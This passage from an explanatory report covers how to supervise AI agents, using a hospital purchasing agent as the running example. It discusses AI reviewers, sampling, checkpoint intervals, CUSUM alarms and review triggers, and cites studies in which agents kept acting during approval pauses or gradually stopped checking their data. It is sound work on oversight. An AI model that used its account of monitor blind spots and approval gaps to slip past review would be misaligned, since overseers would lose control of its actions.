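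They did most of their reviewing after the agent had finished, and they took shortcuts. Several assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the work. They also often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code.

The developers knew that this depended on the quality of the tests. The shortcut is still risky, because METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. The agents also wrote some of the tests. If the purchasing agent reads "replace the pumps' tubing" as a request for pumps and then writes its own test, the test will check for pumps instead of tubing.

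Some developers trusted agents most on subjects they knew least about. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". A buyer who has never loaded an infusion pump is in much the same position when reviewing a specification for tubing.

Their habits varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, while others let agents work almost unchecked on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair, but not every shortcut is safe. For example, a reviewer who glances at the product number will notice that the agent has ordered pumps by mistake, but not that it has used an outdated list.

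The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to wait for the result. If they also waited for the result of runs that last hours, a mistake would have more time to spread.

### Do experienced users supervise less?

People supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off and let everything through in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

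Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve actions one by one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On this reading, the agent's better performance justifies the greater freedom people give it.

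The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that both interruption rates are low. Even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. Not every interruption corrects a mistake, either. In the breakdown the article reproduces, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

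The data don't show which reading is right, because they include interruptions but not the errors that warranted them. Interrupting nine turns in 100 would be close supervision if ten had gone wrong, but not if 40 had. The comparison is also between different people. Everyone in it had signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 were unusually heavy users who may have worked differently from the start. Counting only interruptions also misses later review, and in SWE-chat, users objected after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted one.

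Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step becomes impractical. Anthropic cautions that it can't see any review customers do afterwards, and that its own model made these classifications.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety. The research on rare targets gives this some support, since a buyer who approves every step will see almost only sound ones. But a buyer who steps in only when something goes wrong has to notice that it has, and an order for withdrawn tubing looks the same on the screen as a good one. So the hospital needs another way to direct the buyer's attention.

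### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

An AI reviewer can read every trace without tiring, but its accuracy is uncertain, as the low scores in Sun and colleagues' benchmark showed. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose using AI reviewers to screen the output of medical AI systems, but insist that the reviewers also be validated separately for each quality they judge. For example, an AI reviewer that reliably spots old product lists may still be poor at recognising a misread request.

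Checking how often an AI reviewer agrees with a person can be a misleading way to validate it when errors are rare. Two reviewers who approved everything would agree 100% of the time and catch no errors. Jarmak gives an example that the hospital could apply to 100 orders. Suppose the AI reviewer and a buyer each pass 90 orders and reject ten. They agree on 85 of the passes and five of the rejections, so they agree 90% of the time. But two reviewers who each passed 90% of orders at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

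The hospital therefore has to measure the detection rate on work it knows is faulty, and an ordinary sample won't contain enough of it. If 2% of runs are faulty, a typical sample of 100 has two faulty runs, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The hospital should collect faulty runs on purpose, then account for how rare they are in practice when it estimates how the reviewer will perform in daily use.

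An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent. This is likely if both read the same old product list, or if the reviewer relies on the agent's summary of the request. The models may share weaknesses too. Kellogg and colleagues note that many language models share training data and go through similar tuning, and they recommend testing related models when a weakness is found in one.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may make the same mistakes. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20 out of 100 faulty runs. Only about four runs get past both if their misses are independent, but all 20 do if they miss the same runs. In that case, the second reviewer adds only false alarms.

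Using a different model for the second reviewer may help, but giving it different evidence is often more useful. The second reviewer should read the nurse's original message and the manufacturer's current catalogue, which the agent may never have opened. The hospital can then give both reviewers the same faulty runs and count how many both miss. The result will depend on the models and the documents each receives, so figures from another organisation are only a rough guide.

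### What happens to 10,000 runs

Suppose the purchasing agent completes 10,000 runs and 2% of them are faulty. An AI reviewer catches 80% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags, about one in four, point to real errors. The reviewer wrongly flags about 5% of the sound runs, but there are so many sound runs that these false flags outnumber the real errors it finds.

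Reducing false alarms makes flags much more reliable. If the reviewer flagged 1% of sound runs instead of 5%, it would raise 98 false alarms, and 62% of its flags would be real. Improving the agent lowers the share of flags that are real. If only 0.5% of runs were faulty, the original reviewer would find 40 of the 50 errors and raise about 498 false alarms, so only one flag in 13 would be real. A buyer could easily start dismissing flags as the agent improved.

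The AI reviewer in this example is better than the ones Sun and colleagues tested on cases that did and didn't warrant telling the user something. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the cases that did and 16% of those that didn't. At those rates, it would flag 1,676 of the 10,000 runs, including 108 faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, with rates of 94% and 84%, would catch 188 faulty runs but flag 8,420 in total, which would barely narrow down the runs to check. Those were software cases, and the models used little or no reasoning, so the hospital has to measure its own reviewer before relying on figures such as 80% and 5%.

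The 40 missed runs are harder to deal with than the false alarms, because nothing distinguishes them from the 9,310 sound runs. The hospital can look for them by drawing unflagged runs at random. Each has a 40/9,350 chance of being a miss, or about 0.43%. Someone would have to read about 700 unflagged runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, since (1 − 0.0043)⁷⁰⁰ is about 5%. If the reader recognised only 80% of the misses, the number would rise to about 870.

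A sample of that size gives only a rough estimate of the AI reviewer's detection rate. On average it would contain three misses. If the hospital found exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the total would run from about 8 to 117 misses, or a detection rate of 58% to 95%. If it found none, a total of 40 misses would still be just about plausible.

### Combining the layers

Software checks should come first because they can remove errors without adding many false alarms. Suppose they catch 60 of the 200 faulty runs and the AI reviewer still detects 80% of the other 140, or 112. Together, the two layers catch 172 faulty runs, or 86%. The gain will be smaller if the software mainly catches errors that the AI reviewer would have found.

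The AI reviewer then screens every run that passes the software checks. Kellogg and colleagues propose a similar two-tier arrangement, in which people review the cases flagged by frequent, cheap automated screening. Screening also makes the human reviewer's task easier, because faults are much less rare among flagged runs. In the original example, 2% of all runs are faulty, compared with 25% of flagged runs.

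People who judge flags can remove false alarms, but they can also dismiss real flags, and they can't find errors that the AI reviewer never flagged. If the buyer correctly upholds 90% of the 160 real flags, the hospital catches 144 of the 200 faulty runs, or 72%, which is fewer than the AI reviewer found on its own. Each flag should therefore come with the evidence behind it, such as the nurse's words beside the relevant line of the order. With only "Possible problem with order" to go on, the buyer would have to search the trace and would probably guess.

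The random sample of unflagged work can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected. It has to be random because reviewers can learn little about the rest of the orders from those that look suspicious. If people judge 650 flags and read 700 unflagged runs, they still examine 1,350 of the 10,000, or 13.5%. A hospital that doesn't have time for so much reading could take a smaller sample each month and combine the results, as long as neither the agent nor the AI reviewer has changed much in the meantime.

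The people who read this sample face the hardest conditions, because only about 0.43% of the runs are faulty. To check whether they are still paying attention, the hospital can copy past runs, introduce a known mistake into each copy, such as a withdrawn product number, and mix the copies with the real runs. It must keep the copies away from the ordering system so that nobody can send them to a supplier. Adding 70 of these copies to 700 sampled runs would raise the share of faulty runs to about 9.5%.

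Planted errors also measure detection more precisely than the sample does. If the AI reviewer catches 80 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%. But that rate applies only to the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. If every planted error is a wrong product number, the test doesn't measure how well the reviewer catches misread requests. Errors that the wards report are good models for new planted errors, because they got past the earlier checks.

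It is less clear whether planted errors make people better at finding real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting them into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. In Wolfe's experiments, bursts of frequent targets helped but also increased false alarms. The hospital could try a short practice session with many planted errors and immediate feedback, followed by ordinary reviewing without feedback, and track misses and false alarms to see whether the session helps.

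Someone should also look at the confirmed errors together, because each reviewer may see too few of them to notice a pattern. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model to write three kinds of summary, each of which occasionally leaves something out. Staff discover that the omissions occur when the input is too long only after they combine the reports. The purchasing agent's mistakes could be scattered in the same way, with one wrong order on each of six wards, all caused by the same outdated list.

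## How often should an agent's work be reviewed?

The hospital needs three review schedules. Checkpoints within a long run limit how long an error can spread before someone corrects it. A daily sample of finished runs shows whether the agent has started making more mistakes. Every few months, the hospital also needs to re-examine the whole deployment, including the reviewers. It can calculate the checkpoint interval and the sample size from costs and error rates, but the timing of the re-examination is largely a matter of judgment.

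### Checkpoints within a run

Suppose the hospital asks the purchasing agent to rewrite the order templates for every ward, a job that takes several days. Wards start using each template as soon as the agent finishes it. Each review costs $20 of a buyer's time. The agent makes a serious error about once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times an hour. Each error costs the hospital $50 for every hour it goes undetected, because the ward keeps ordering from the faulty template.

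If the buyer reviews the work every T hours, the reviews cost 20/T dollars an hour. An error can start at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts half an interval before the next one. With review cost c, error rate r and harm k per undetected hour, the total cost per hour is

c/T + rkT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + rk/2, equals zero, which gives

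T = √(2c/(rk)).

For the templates, T is √(2 × 20/(0.02 × 50)) = √40, or about 6.3 hours. Reviews and undetected errors then cost about $3.16 an hour each, or $6.32 together. Computer engineers use a version of this rule, Young's formula, to decide how often to save a long computation's progress. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives the same explanation, that waste is lowest when the time spent saving equals the expected time lost to errors.

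Rough figures are good enough. If the error rate were four times as high, the best interval would only halve. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by 25%, to $7.91 an hour. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that frequent or rushed approval requests can make people review less well. The formula doesn't include this effect, so when two intervals cost about the same, the longer one may be the better choice.

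The review cost in the formula should include only the fixed cost of each review, such as the time a buyer needs to open the trace and remember what the job was about. Reading the work takes about the same total time however often the hospital reviews it, so it doesn't affect the best interval. If only $5 of the $20 were fixed, the best interval would be 3.2 hours.

If each of the buyer's reviews independently finds half of the errors present, instead of all of them as assumed so far, an error survives one review on average. It therefore lasts 1.5 intervals instead of half an interval. The best interval falls to √(20/1.5), or about 3.7 hours, and the total cost rises to about $11 an hour.

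Reviewing more often helps only if a later review can find what an earlier one missed. Suppose the buyer always finds half of the errors and never finds the other half, perhaps because nothing in a template shows which pump the ward uses. The review interval then matters only for the errors the buyer can see, which start at a rate of 0.01 an hour, and the best interval rises to 8.9 hours. The other errors keep costing $50 an hour each until a different reviewer finds them or a ward complains. The buyer's detection rate is 50% whether or not the same errors are missed each time, so the hospital also needs to know whether the misses repeat. It can find out by giving the reviewer the same faulty work twice, with some weeks in between if the reviewer is a person.

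Reviewing at intervals, however short, can't prevent harm that is immediate and irreversible. If the agent permanently deletes a ward's order history, a review ten minutes later is no better than one the next day. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a check before execution can stop an irreversible action, whereas analysing the trace afterwards can't. The hospital should therefore require a check before every such action, and that check should be able to block it. Jarmak warns that an advisory check can record a rejection while the action still goes ahead.

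### Experiments with checkpoint intervals

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a close variant of the formula for how often to check an agent during a run. In this version, an agent that fails a check returns to the last checkpoint and redoes the whole segment. It loses all the work since that checkpoint, wherever the error began, instead of half of it on average, so the formula no longer includes the 2. The best number of steps between checks is roughly √(c/ε), where c is the number of model calls a check takes and ε is the error rate per step.

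The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps, and it made an error in about 4.9% of steps. A program acted as a perfect checker, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. They correctly predicted that, of the intervals they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would use the fewest calls in total. In a separate comparison, 1 of 100 chains failed with a check every four steps, while 49 of 100 chains from a different set failed without checks.

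The task was artificial, and a hospital buyer's checks are not always correct and don't all take the same effort. Zhao and colleagues also show that if the effort of a check grows in proportion to the work it covers, it is best to check after every step.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with extra checks along the way. A model determined when to add the extra checks, based on the agent's accuracy and the time needed to check, diagnose and redo its work.

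The extra checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time because participants had fewer steps to consider. The saving would probably be smaller with a reliable agent, because every task in this comparison contained an error. The researchers only simulated other schedules, so the experiment supports checking along the way but doesn't establish the best interval.

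More frequent checks made less difference in *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), which tested agents separately on desktop software and on websites. An AI reviewer checked their work either every five steps or only when they tried to finish. Scores were 0.8 to 1.6 points higher with checks every five steps, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of review intervals. GPT-5.2 reviewed a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash while the agent worked on 300 software problems. Without review, the agent solved 17% of them. The reviewer could give advice or discard the agent's next step and make it try again. An adaptive schedule started with a review every five steps. The interval grew by two steps after each review that found nothing serious, up to 20, and returned to five after a serious error.

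| Review schedule | Problems solved | Reviews per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 | 1.18 million |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 | 1.20 million |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 | 1.03 million |
| Adaptive | 42.3% | 5.9 | 1.03 million |

The adaptive schedule did about as well as reviewing every three steps, with fewer than half as many reviews. The difference in results was not statistically significant, so the adaptive schedule seems to have saved reviews without finding more errors. The reviewer's abilities also mattered. A simpler reviewer that could only add advice every five steps helped the agent solve 34% of the problems, compared with 42% for the one that could discard a step.

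The best interval also depended on how hard the problem was for the agent. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used an agent built on GPT-5-mini and separated the problems it had solved without review from those it had failed. It solved 23.9% of the previously failed problems with a review every three steps and 14.2% with one every 15. On the previously solved problems, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval. This fits the formula, in which the best interval is shorter when the error rate is higher. Newer agents may gain less from any schedule, since adaptive review raised GPT-5-mini's overall result by only 4.7 points, compared with 25.3 for the weaker Gemini model.

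These studies count steps instead of hours, which makes sense because an agent may spend an hour waiting for a supplier or make 50 tool calls in a few minutes. By default, the procedure that Sun and colleagues added to Codex calls for a review of the results after ten tool calls or five minutes of execution, not counting time spent waiting for the user. Reviews scheduled by step count can still miss short jobs. In 23 of the 284 failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, the agent finished before the first review was due, so every run also needs a check at the end.

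None of these experiments compared schedules for sampling finished runs or re-examining a deployment, so the hospital has to base those schedules on statistics and methods from other industries.

### How many finished runs to sample

Most of the purchasing agent's runs take only minutes, so people review them afterwards. If 2% of runs are faulty, a random sample of 149 runs has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty run (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). If reviewers recognise only 60% of faults, each run has a 1.2% chance of revealing one, and the hospital needs to review 249 runs for a 95% chance of finding a fault. At 20 reviews a day, the two samples take about 8 and 13 days.

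Reviews that find no faults only put an upper limit on the fault rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no faults in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 150 reviews without a fault are still compatible with a rate of up to about 2%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. If reviewers find only 60% of faults, the limit for 300 clean reviews rises to about 1.7%. To show that fewer than one run in 1,000 is faulty, even reviewers who caught every fault would need about 3,000 clean reviews, or 150 days at 20 a day.

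The number of runs in the sample matters much more than the share of all runs it represents. The hospital can learn nearly as much about 10,000 runs as about 1,000 by reviewing a sample of 149. If it always reviews 5% of runs, it will learn too little about an agent that few people use and may review more runs than it needs to for a heavily used one.

If three of the 149 runs are faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate is about 0.4% to 5.8%. The interval would be wider if faults came in clusters, for example when one outdated list causes faults in several orders.

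### Noticing a rise in the fault rate

The hospital will usually notice sooner that the agent has become worse if it updates a running total after every review than if it collects a new sample of 149 runs for each check. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is a standard method from statistical quality control that suits this purpose. Kellogg and colleagues expect statistical quality control to help set the thresholds for monitoring medical AI.

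Suppose the hospital wants to know when the fault rate rises from 2% to 6%. A faulty run is three times as likely at the higher rate, which counts as ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10 units of evidence for a rise. A sound run is slightly less likely, which counts as ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042. The first number is about 26 times the size of the second, so the hospital adds 26 points for each faulty run and subtracts one for each sound run. It never lets the total fall below zero, so that a long good record can't hide a recent decline. It investigates when the total reaches 80.

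At a 2% fault rate, an average of about 49 sound runs follow each fault, which is usually enough to bring the total back to zero. At 6%, only about 16 sound runs follow, so some of the points from each fault usually remain. If the rate rises to 6% when the total is zero, the total reaches 80 after an average of about 106 reviewed runs, or just over five days at 20 runs a day. If the rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once every 2,100 reviewed runs, or 105 days.

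Lowering the alarm level to 60 would cut the average delay to about 75 runs, or just under four days. But false alarms would then come about every 780 runs, or 39 days. The right level depends on how much work an investigation takes and how much harm a few more days of faulty orders would do.

The alarm comes much later when reviewers miss faults. If they find 60% of faults, a rise in the fault rate from 2% to 6% looks like a rise from 1.2% to 3.6%. With the same points and an alarm level of 80, the hospital would notice after about 330 runs, or more than 16 days. Recalculating the points for the lower rates would recover much of the lost time.

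*E-valuator* (2025) applies a related method, sequential hypothesis testing, within single runs. AI reviewers can already score each of an agent's actions, but the scores alone don't guarantee how often flagging a run will be a mistake. The method is meant to provide that guarantee.

### When to tighten or relax review

Factories have long adjusted how strictly they inspect goods according to recent results. The best-known rules are in ISO 2859-1, which grew out of the US military standard MIL-STD-105 (Vandenbemden, 2026). According to ISO (1999), switching between levels of inspection is meant to protect the customer when quality falls and reduce inspection costs when it is good. That edition also covered records and administrative procedures, so its approach could plausibly apply to purchase orders.

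SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out the rules as follows:

| Current inspection | Recent results | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail | Tightened inspection |
| Tightened | Five consecutive batches pass | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | Five batches fail | Inspection stops |
| Normal | A score for good results reaches 30 | Reduced inspection |
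| Reduced | One batch fails | Normal inspection |

SQC Online doesn't specify which edition it follows. The current one is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). BSI's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) lists changes in that edition, including a formal procedure for skipping some batches.

The hospital could treat each day's 20 reviewed runs as a batch that fails if two or more are faulty, and tighten review when at least two days in any five fail. At a 2% fault rate, a day fails 6% of the time and the chance of two or more failed days in five is about 3%, so the rule would rarely tighten review without good reason. At a 6% fault rate, those chances rise to 34% and 55%.

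Under tightened review, the buyer could read 40 runs a day, and a day would still fail if two or more were faulty. If the fault rate has returned to 2%, the chance of passing five days in a row is about 35%. If it is still 6%, the chance is about 0.2%, so the hospital is unlikely to relax review while the problem continues. More reviews won't fix the agent, so after five failed days the hospital should suspend it until someone has fixed the cause.

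Even when an agent is doing well, reviewing fewer runs means that a later decline takes longer to detect. If the hospital cuts its sample from 20 runs a day to five, the CUSUM still needs about 106 reviews to detect a rise to 6%, but collecting them takes 21 days instead of five. Wang and colleagues' results also give some reason to relax review slowly. When they lengthened the interval by four steps at a time instead of two, the share of problems solved fell from 42% to 37%, and with six steps it fell to 34%.

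The hospital should keep the check before an irreversible action, however good the agent's record is. That record is also little evidence of how a replacement will perform. The 1999 standard's rules were intended for a continuing series of batches, and an agent with a new underlying model starts a new series. The hospital should return to normal or tightened review after such a change, even if the old agent had qualified for reduced review.

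### Why some reviews should come at random times

Some causes of error follow a timetable. If a supplier updates its stock file overnight, the agent's copy may be accurate in the morning and wrong by late afternoon. A buyer who always reviews the morning's orders will miss the problem. People also change how they work when they know the review schedule. Nurses may write clearer requests on review days, which makes the agent look better than it is on other days.

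Once all the day's runs are complete, a program can draw 20 of them at random for review. The sample size and CUSUM calculations depend on the draw being random.

If reviews during a long run came completely at random, once every 6.3 hours on average, an error would last an average of 6.3 hours before the next review. That is twice as long as on a fixed 6.3-hour schedule, because more errors begin in the long gaps than in the short ones. The hospital can avoid most of the extra delay by dividing the run into 6.3-hour blocks and reviewing at a random moment in each. An error would then last about 3.7 hours on average before the next review, compared with 3.2 on the fixed schedule.

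### Re-examining the whole deployment

The hospital should recheck the assumptions behind its other schedules every few months. It should remeasure how long a review takes, how often errors occur, how much harm they cause and how many the reviewers find. It should also check whether the age limits for sources still match how often those sources change, and whether wards now ask the agent to do things it wasn't meant to do.

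No formula gives the right interval between re-examinations. Kellogg and colleagues say that the frequency of evaluation for medical AI still has to be worked out through experience. Three months is a reasonable start for the hospital because the buyer reviews 1,300 runs in those 65 working days, enough to give a useful estimate of the fault rate. If 26 are faulty, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1.3% to 2.9%, much narrower than after 149 runs. The first re-examination should come sooner, perhaps after a month, because the initial costs and error rates will be mostly guesses.

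Reviewers should read some traces as well as the totals, because an agent's habits can change while its fault rate stays the same. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed 106 agents through 20 data analysis tasks each. The agents examined the data before analysing it in 83% of the first ten tasks but only 68% of the last ten. The share of wrong or missing answers hardly changed, from 31% to 29%.

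The agents apparently did the tasks in the same order, so the later tasks may have given them less reason to check. But agents that had checked more often in earlier tasks were somewhat less likely to get the next one wrong. If the purchasing agent stopped checking pump models, the hospital could see the change in its traces before any unsuitable tubing arrived.

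## Which events should trigger a review at once?

The hospital should review the agent immediately when it is about to do something it can't undo, when its evidence conflicts or has expired, when a run stops making progress, when someone changes the system around it, or when a ward reports a problem. Any of these can happen between scheduled reviews. The trigger must also pause the affected work, or the agent may finish an action before the buyer can reject it.

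### Five groups of triggers

The thresholds below are starting points for the purchasing agent.

| Group | Signal | Sample threshold | Error it tends to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Irreversible, costly or unusual step | Any order the supplier won't take back; possible loss above $1,250; over three times the ward's usual quantity | Misread task |
| Evidence | Conflicting or expired source, missing requirement | Any source past its maximum age; any conflict that would change the order; no pump model | Outdated source; operationally wrong order |
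| Run | Loop, repeated failure, rising cost, changed plan | Same call three times with the same result; twice the usual cost; new product, quantity or delivery date | Misread task, especially a dropped constraint |
| System | New model, prompt, tool, policy or data source | Every change, with a review of the next 59 runs | Any of the three, often in many runs |
| Outcome | Complaint, override, reversal, incident | One report of possible harm; two overrides for the same reason in a month | Operationally wrong order |

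The $1,250 threshold assumes that a review costs $20, 2% of orders are faulty and a review finds 80% of the faults. Reviewing an order is then worthwhile if 0.02 × 0.8 × the loss from a faulty order exceeds $20, which means a loss above $1,250. The loss can differ greatly from the order's price. A faulty $60 order for tubing could cost the hospital far more than $1,250 if it leaves a ward without working pumps, while the hospital might return a faulty $3,000 order for the price of postage.

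An agent's good record with one kind of action is weak evidence that it can handle another. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that has restarted a service hundreds of times without trouble, which doesn't show that it can safely replace passwords. Likewise, an agent that has placed 500 good orders for gloves still needs a review of its first order for tubing.

Evidence can also change after the agent has used it. *Async-RBench* (2026), which tests agents that receive results at different times, includes cases where a late result corrects provisional information and cases where an old result arrives after a newer one. If the agent uses a provisional stock figure to plan an order, the arrival of the confirmed figure should trigger a review of whatever the agent did in the meantime.

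A sample configuration in *Agent-Native Applications* limits a run to $1 and 180 seconds, and its coordinating agent to 25 tool calls. The hospital should base its own limits on the cost and length of ordinary runs.

A change of plan is a poor trigger for review unless the hospital defines it narrowly. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents answering difficult research questions. On one set of web-search questions, 86.8% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. Reviewing every change would interrupt most of these runs, so the hospital should review only changes that affect what the ward receives.

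After a change to the system, the agent's old record is only weak evidence of how it will perform. As in the tubing trial, reviewing 59 new cases gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one case in 20. Runs already under way also need attention. Under the rule in *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), the system rejects a proposal that depended on the old version, and the agent loads the current information and restarts from a checkpoint.

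When the hospital records outcomes, it should count corrections as overrides, as when a buyer changes the quantity before clicking "approve". Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting details such as its time range. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the error if left alone.

One bad outcome should also prompt a search for others with the same cause. If a ward reports tubing that doesn't fit, someone should find every order based on the same specification, including those not yet delivered. A serious incident may also create legal duties.

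### What happens after a trigger

The hospital should pause everything that depends on the doubtful point and as little else as possible. If one order has a strange quantity, only that order needs to wait, but if a product has been withdrawn, the hospital should pause every order for it. If a new model starts misreading requests, the hospital should stop the agent on all wards.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) tested narrow pauses while a transfer awaited approval. When the software held only what that transfer depended on, all 16 unrelated transfers went ahead and the approval remained valid. When it also let through a competing transfer that drew on the same resources, the grounds for every pending approval no longer applied. Two orders drawing on the last $1,000 of a ward's budget would conflict in the same way.

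The alert should go to the person who can answer the question: the nurse if the request is unclear, the technician if the tubing may not fit, or the buyer if suppliers disagree. That person needs the authority to reject the order, ask for more evidence or let the run continue. Jarmak recommends a message that gives the outcome at stake, a question answerable in one line, the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide. For the tubing, it might read:

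"Ward 6 needs tubing by Friday, but the usual supplier has none. Should the agent order from a supplier that delivers the following Tuesday? You can approve, reject or ask the ward. The agent recommends approving, but it can't decide because it has no information on whether the ward can wait."

The nurse's message and the supplier's stock notice should appear alongside. For the most consequential orders, the hospital could hide the recommendation until the buyer has answered. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 people in which steps that made participants think first reduced their overreliance on AI, although participants liked the most effective steps least.

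If nobody answers, the order shouldn't go ahead. In *Right to History* (2026), a request that reaches its time limit counts as rejected. But this can leave a ward without tubing just because a buyer was away. The hospital could alert a deputy after 30 minutes, then cancel the request after two hours and tell the nurse, who might otherwise assume that the tubing is coming. Staff also need an emergency override that records who used it, why, and what someone must check afterwards.

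The agent already has to recheck stock and prices after an approval, and *Faramesh* (2026) includes such a check by evaluating the action again under current conditions. The order itself must not change after approval, so *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the exact request so that the action the approver saw is the one that runs.

### When the rejection comes too late

An agent that keeps acting during a review can make the reviewer's decision irrelevant. Suppose the agent asks the buyer to approve an order from a new supplier and at the same time cancels the old order, which it can do without approval. If the buyer then rejects the new supplier, the ward has no order.

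*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five could pause for approval before an action, but in all five, another action that began in the same step went through during the pause. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models.

A faster reply from the buyer wouldn't have helped, because the other action finished before anyone could respond. But the problem was limited to actions scheduled alongside the approval request. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, all 577 such actions ran during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did. The problem may be uncommon in everyday use, since the models made changes one at a time on a more natural set of tasks.

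Cancelling a run may not stop an action the agent has already sent. In tests reported in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), the software acknowledged a cancellation and then accepted the action anyway, unless a check at the destination blocked it. The hospital should therefore put its final check in the ordering system, which can refuse any order or cancellation that lacks a valid approval. Khan built a similar gate outside the agent's framework, and it blocked every failure of this kind found in the study, provided all actions passed through it.

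A further check can stop later work from building on an unapproved result. Before the agent continues, the check in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) compares what an action changed with what someone approved. On 12 business tasks, it rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault and let every sound execution through. The hospital could compare the supplier's confirmation with the approved order before the agent books the expense.

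### Reviewing only at defined events

In *Agent-MD*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used event-based review in a long scientific project. They simulated how five versions of a clay mineral lose water as humidity falls from 90% to 30% and then 10%. Each simulation started from the accepted result at the previous humidity, so a wrong result could carry forward.

An ordinary program ran the simulations in segments. After each one, it checked measures such as whether the water content had settled, then continued, accepted the result or paused for review. Five events could call for a review:

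- a result that settled in an unusual way
- conflicting records of where a starting file came from
- a failure the program didn't recognise
- a situation that needed interpretation
- a completed batch for which the researchers had requested a review

The program put the relevant records in a file that a person or an AI reviewer built on GPT-5.5 could read. The AI reviewer could only recommend an action, and the only setting it could propose changing was the length of the next segment. Its recommendation had to pass a separate check before taking effect. The program merged repeated alarms about the same error and limited the number of calls to the AI reviewer. If the AI reviewer was unavailable or gave an invalid answer, the case went to a person.

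The program completed 120 segments and all 15 combinations of clay and humidity. It paused for review once and never called the AI reviewer. Some combinations needed one segment and another needed 24, so a fixed length would have suited them poorly.

The only pause came from a mistake in the program's own rules. The program had counted 60.1 million simulation steps towards the limit for one humidity level, but 42.1 million of them belonged to the previous level. The researchers corrected the count and resumed without repeating any work. They later gave the AI reviewer the evidence, but not the answers, from this case and an earlier one involving a misleading file, and it diagnosed both correctly.

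Two cases are too few to establish how reliable the AI reviewer is, and Wang, Yin and colleagues didn't compare their method with continuous AI review or with human review alone. The triggers rarely interrupted the work, pausing it once in 120 segments, but that count doesn't measure how many errors they missed. The approach suits simulations better than hospital orders, because a program can measure whether water content has settled but can't measure what a nurse meant.

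### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

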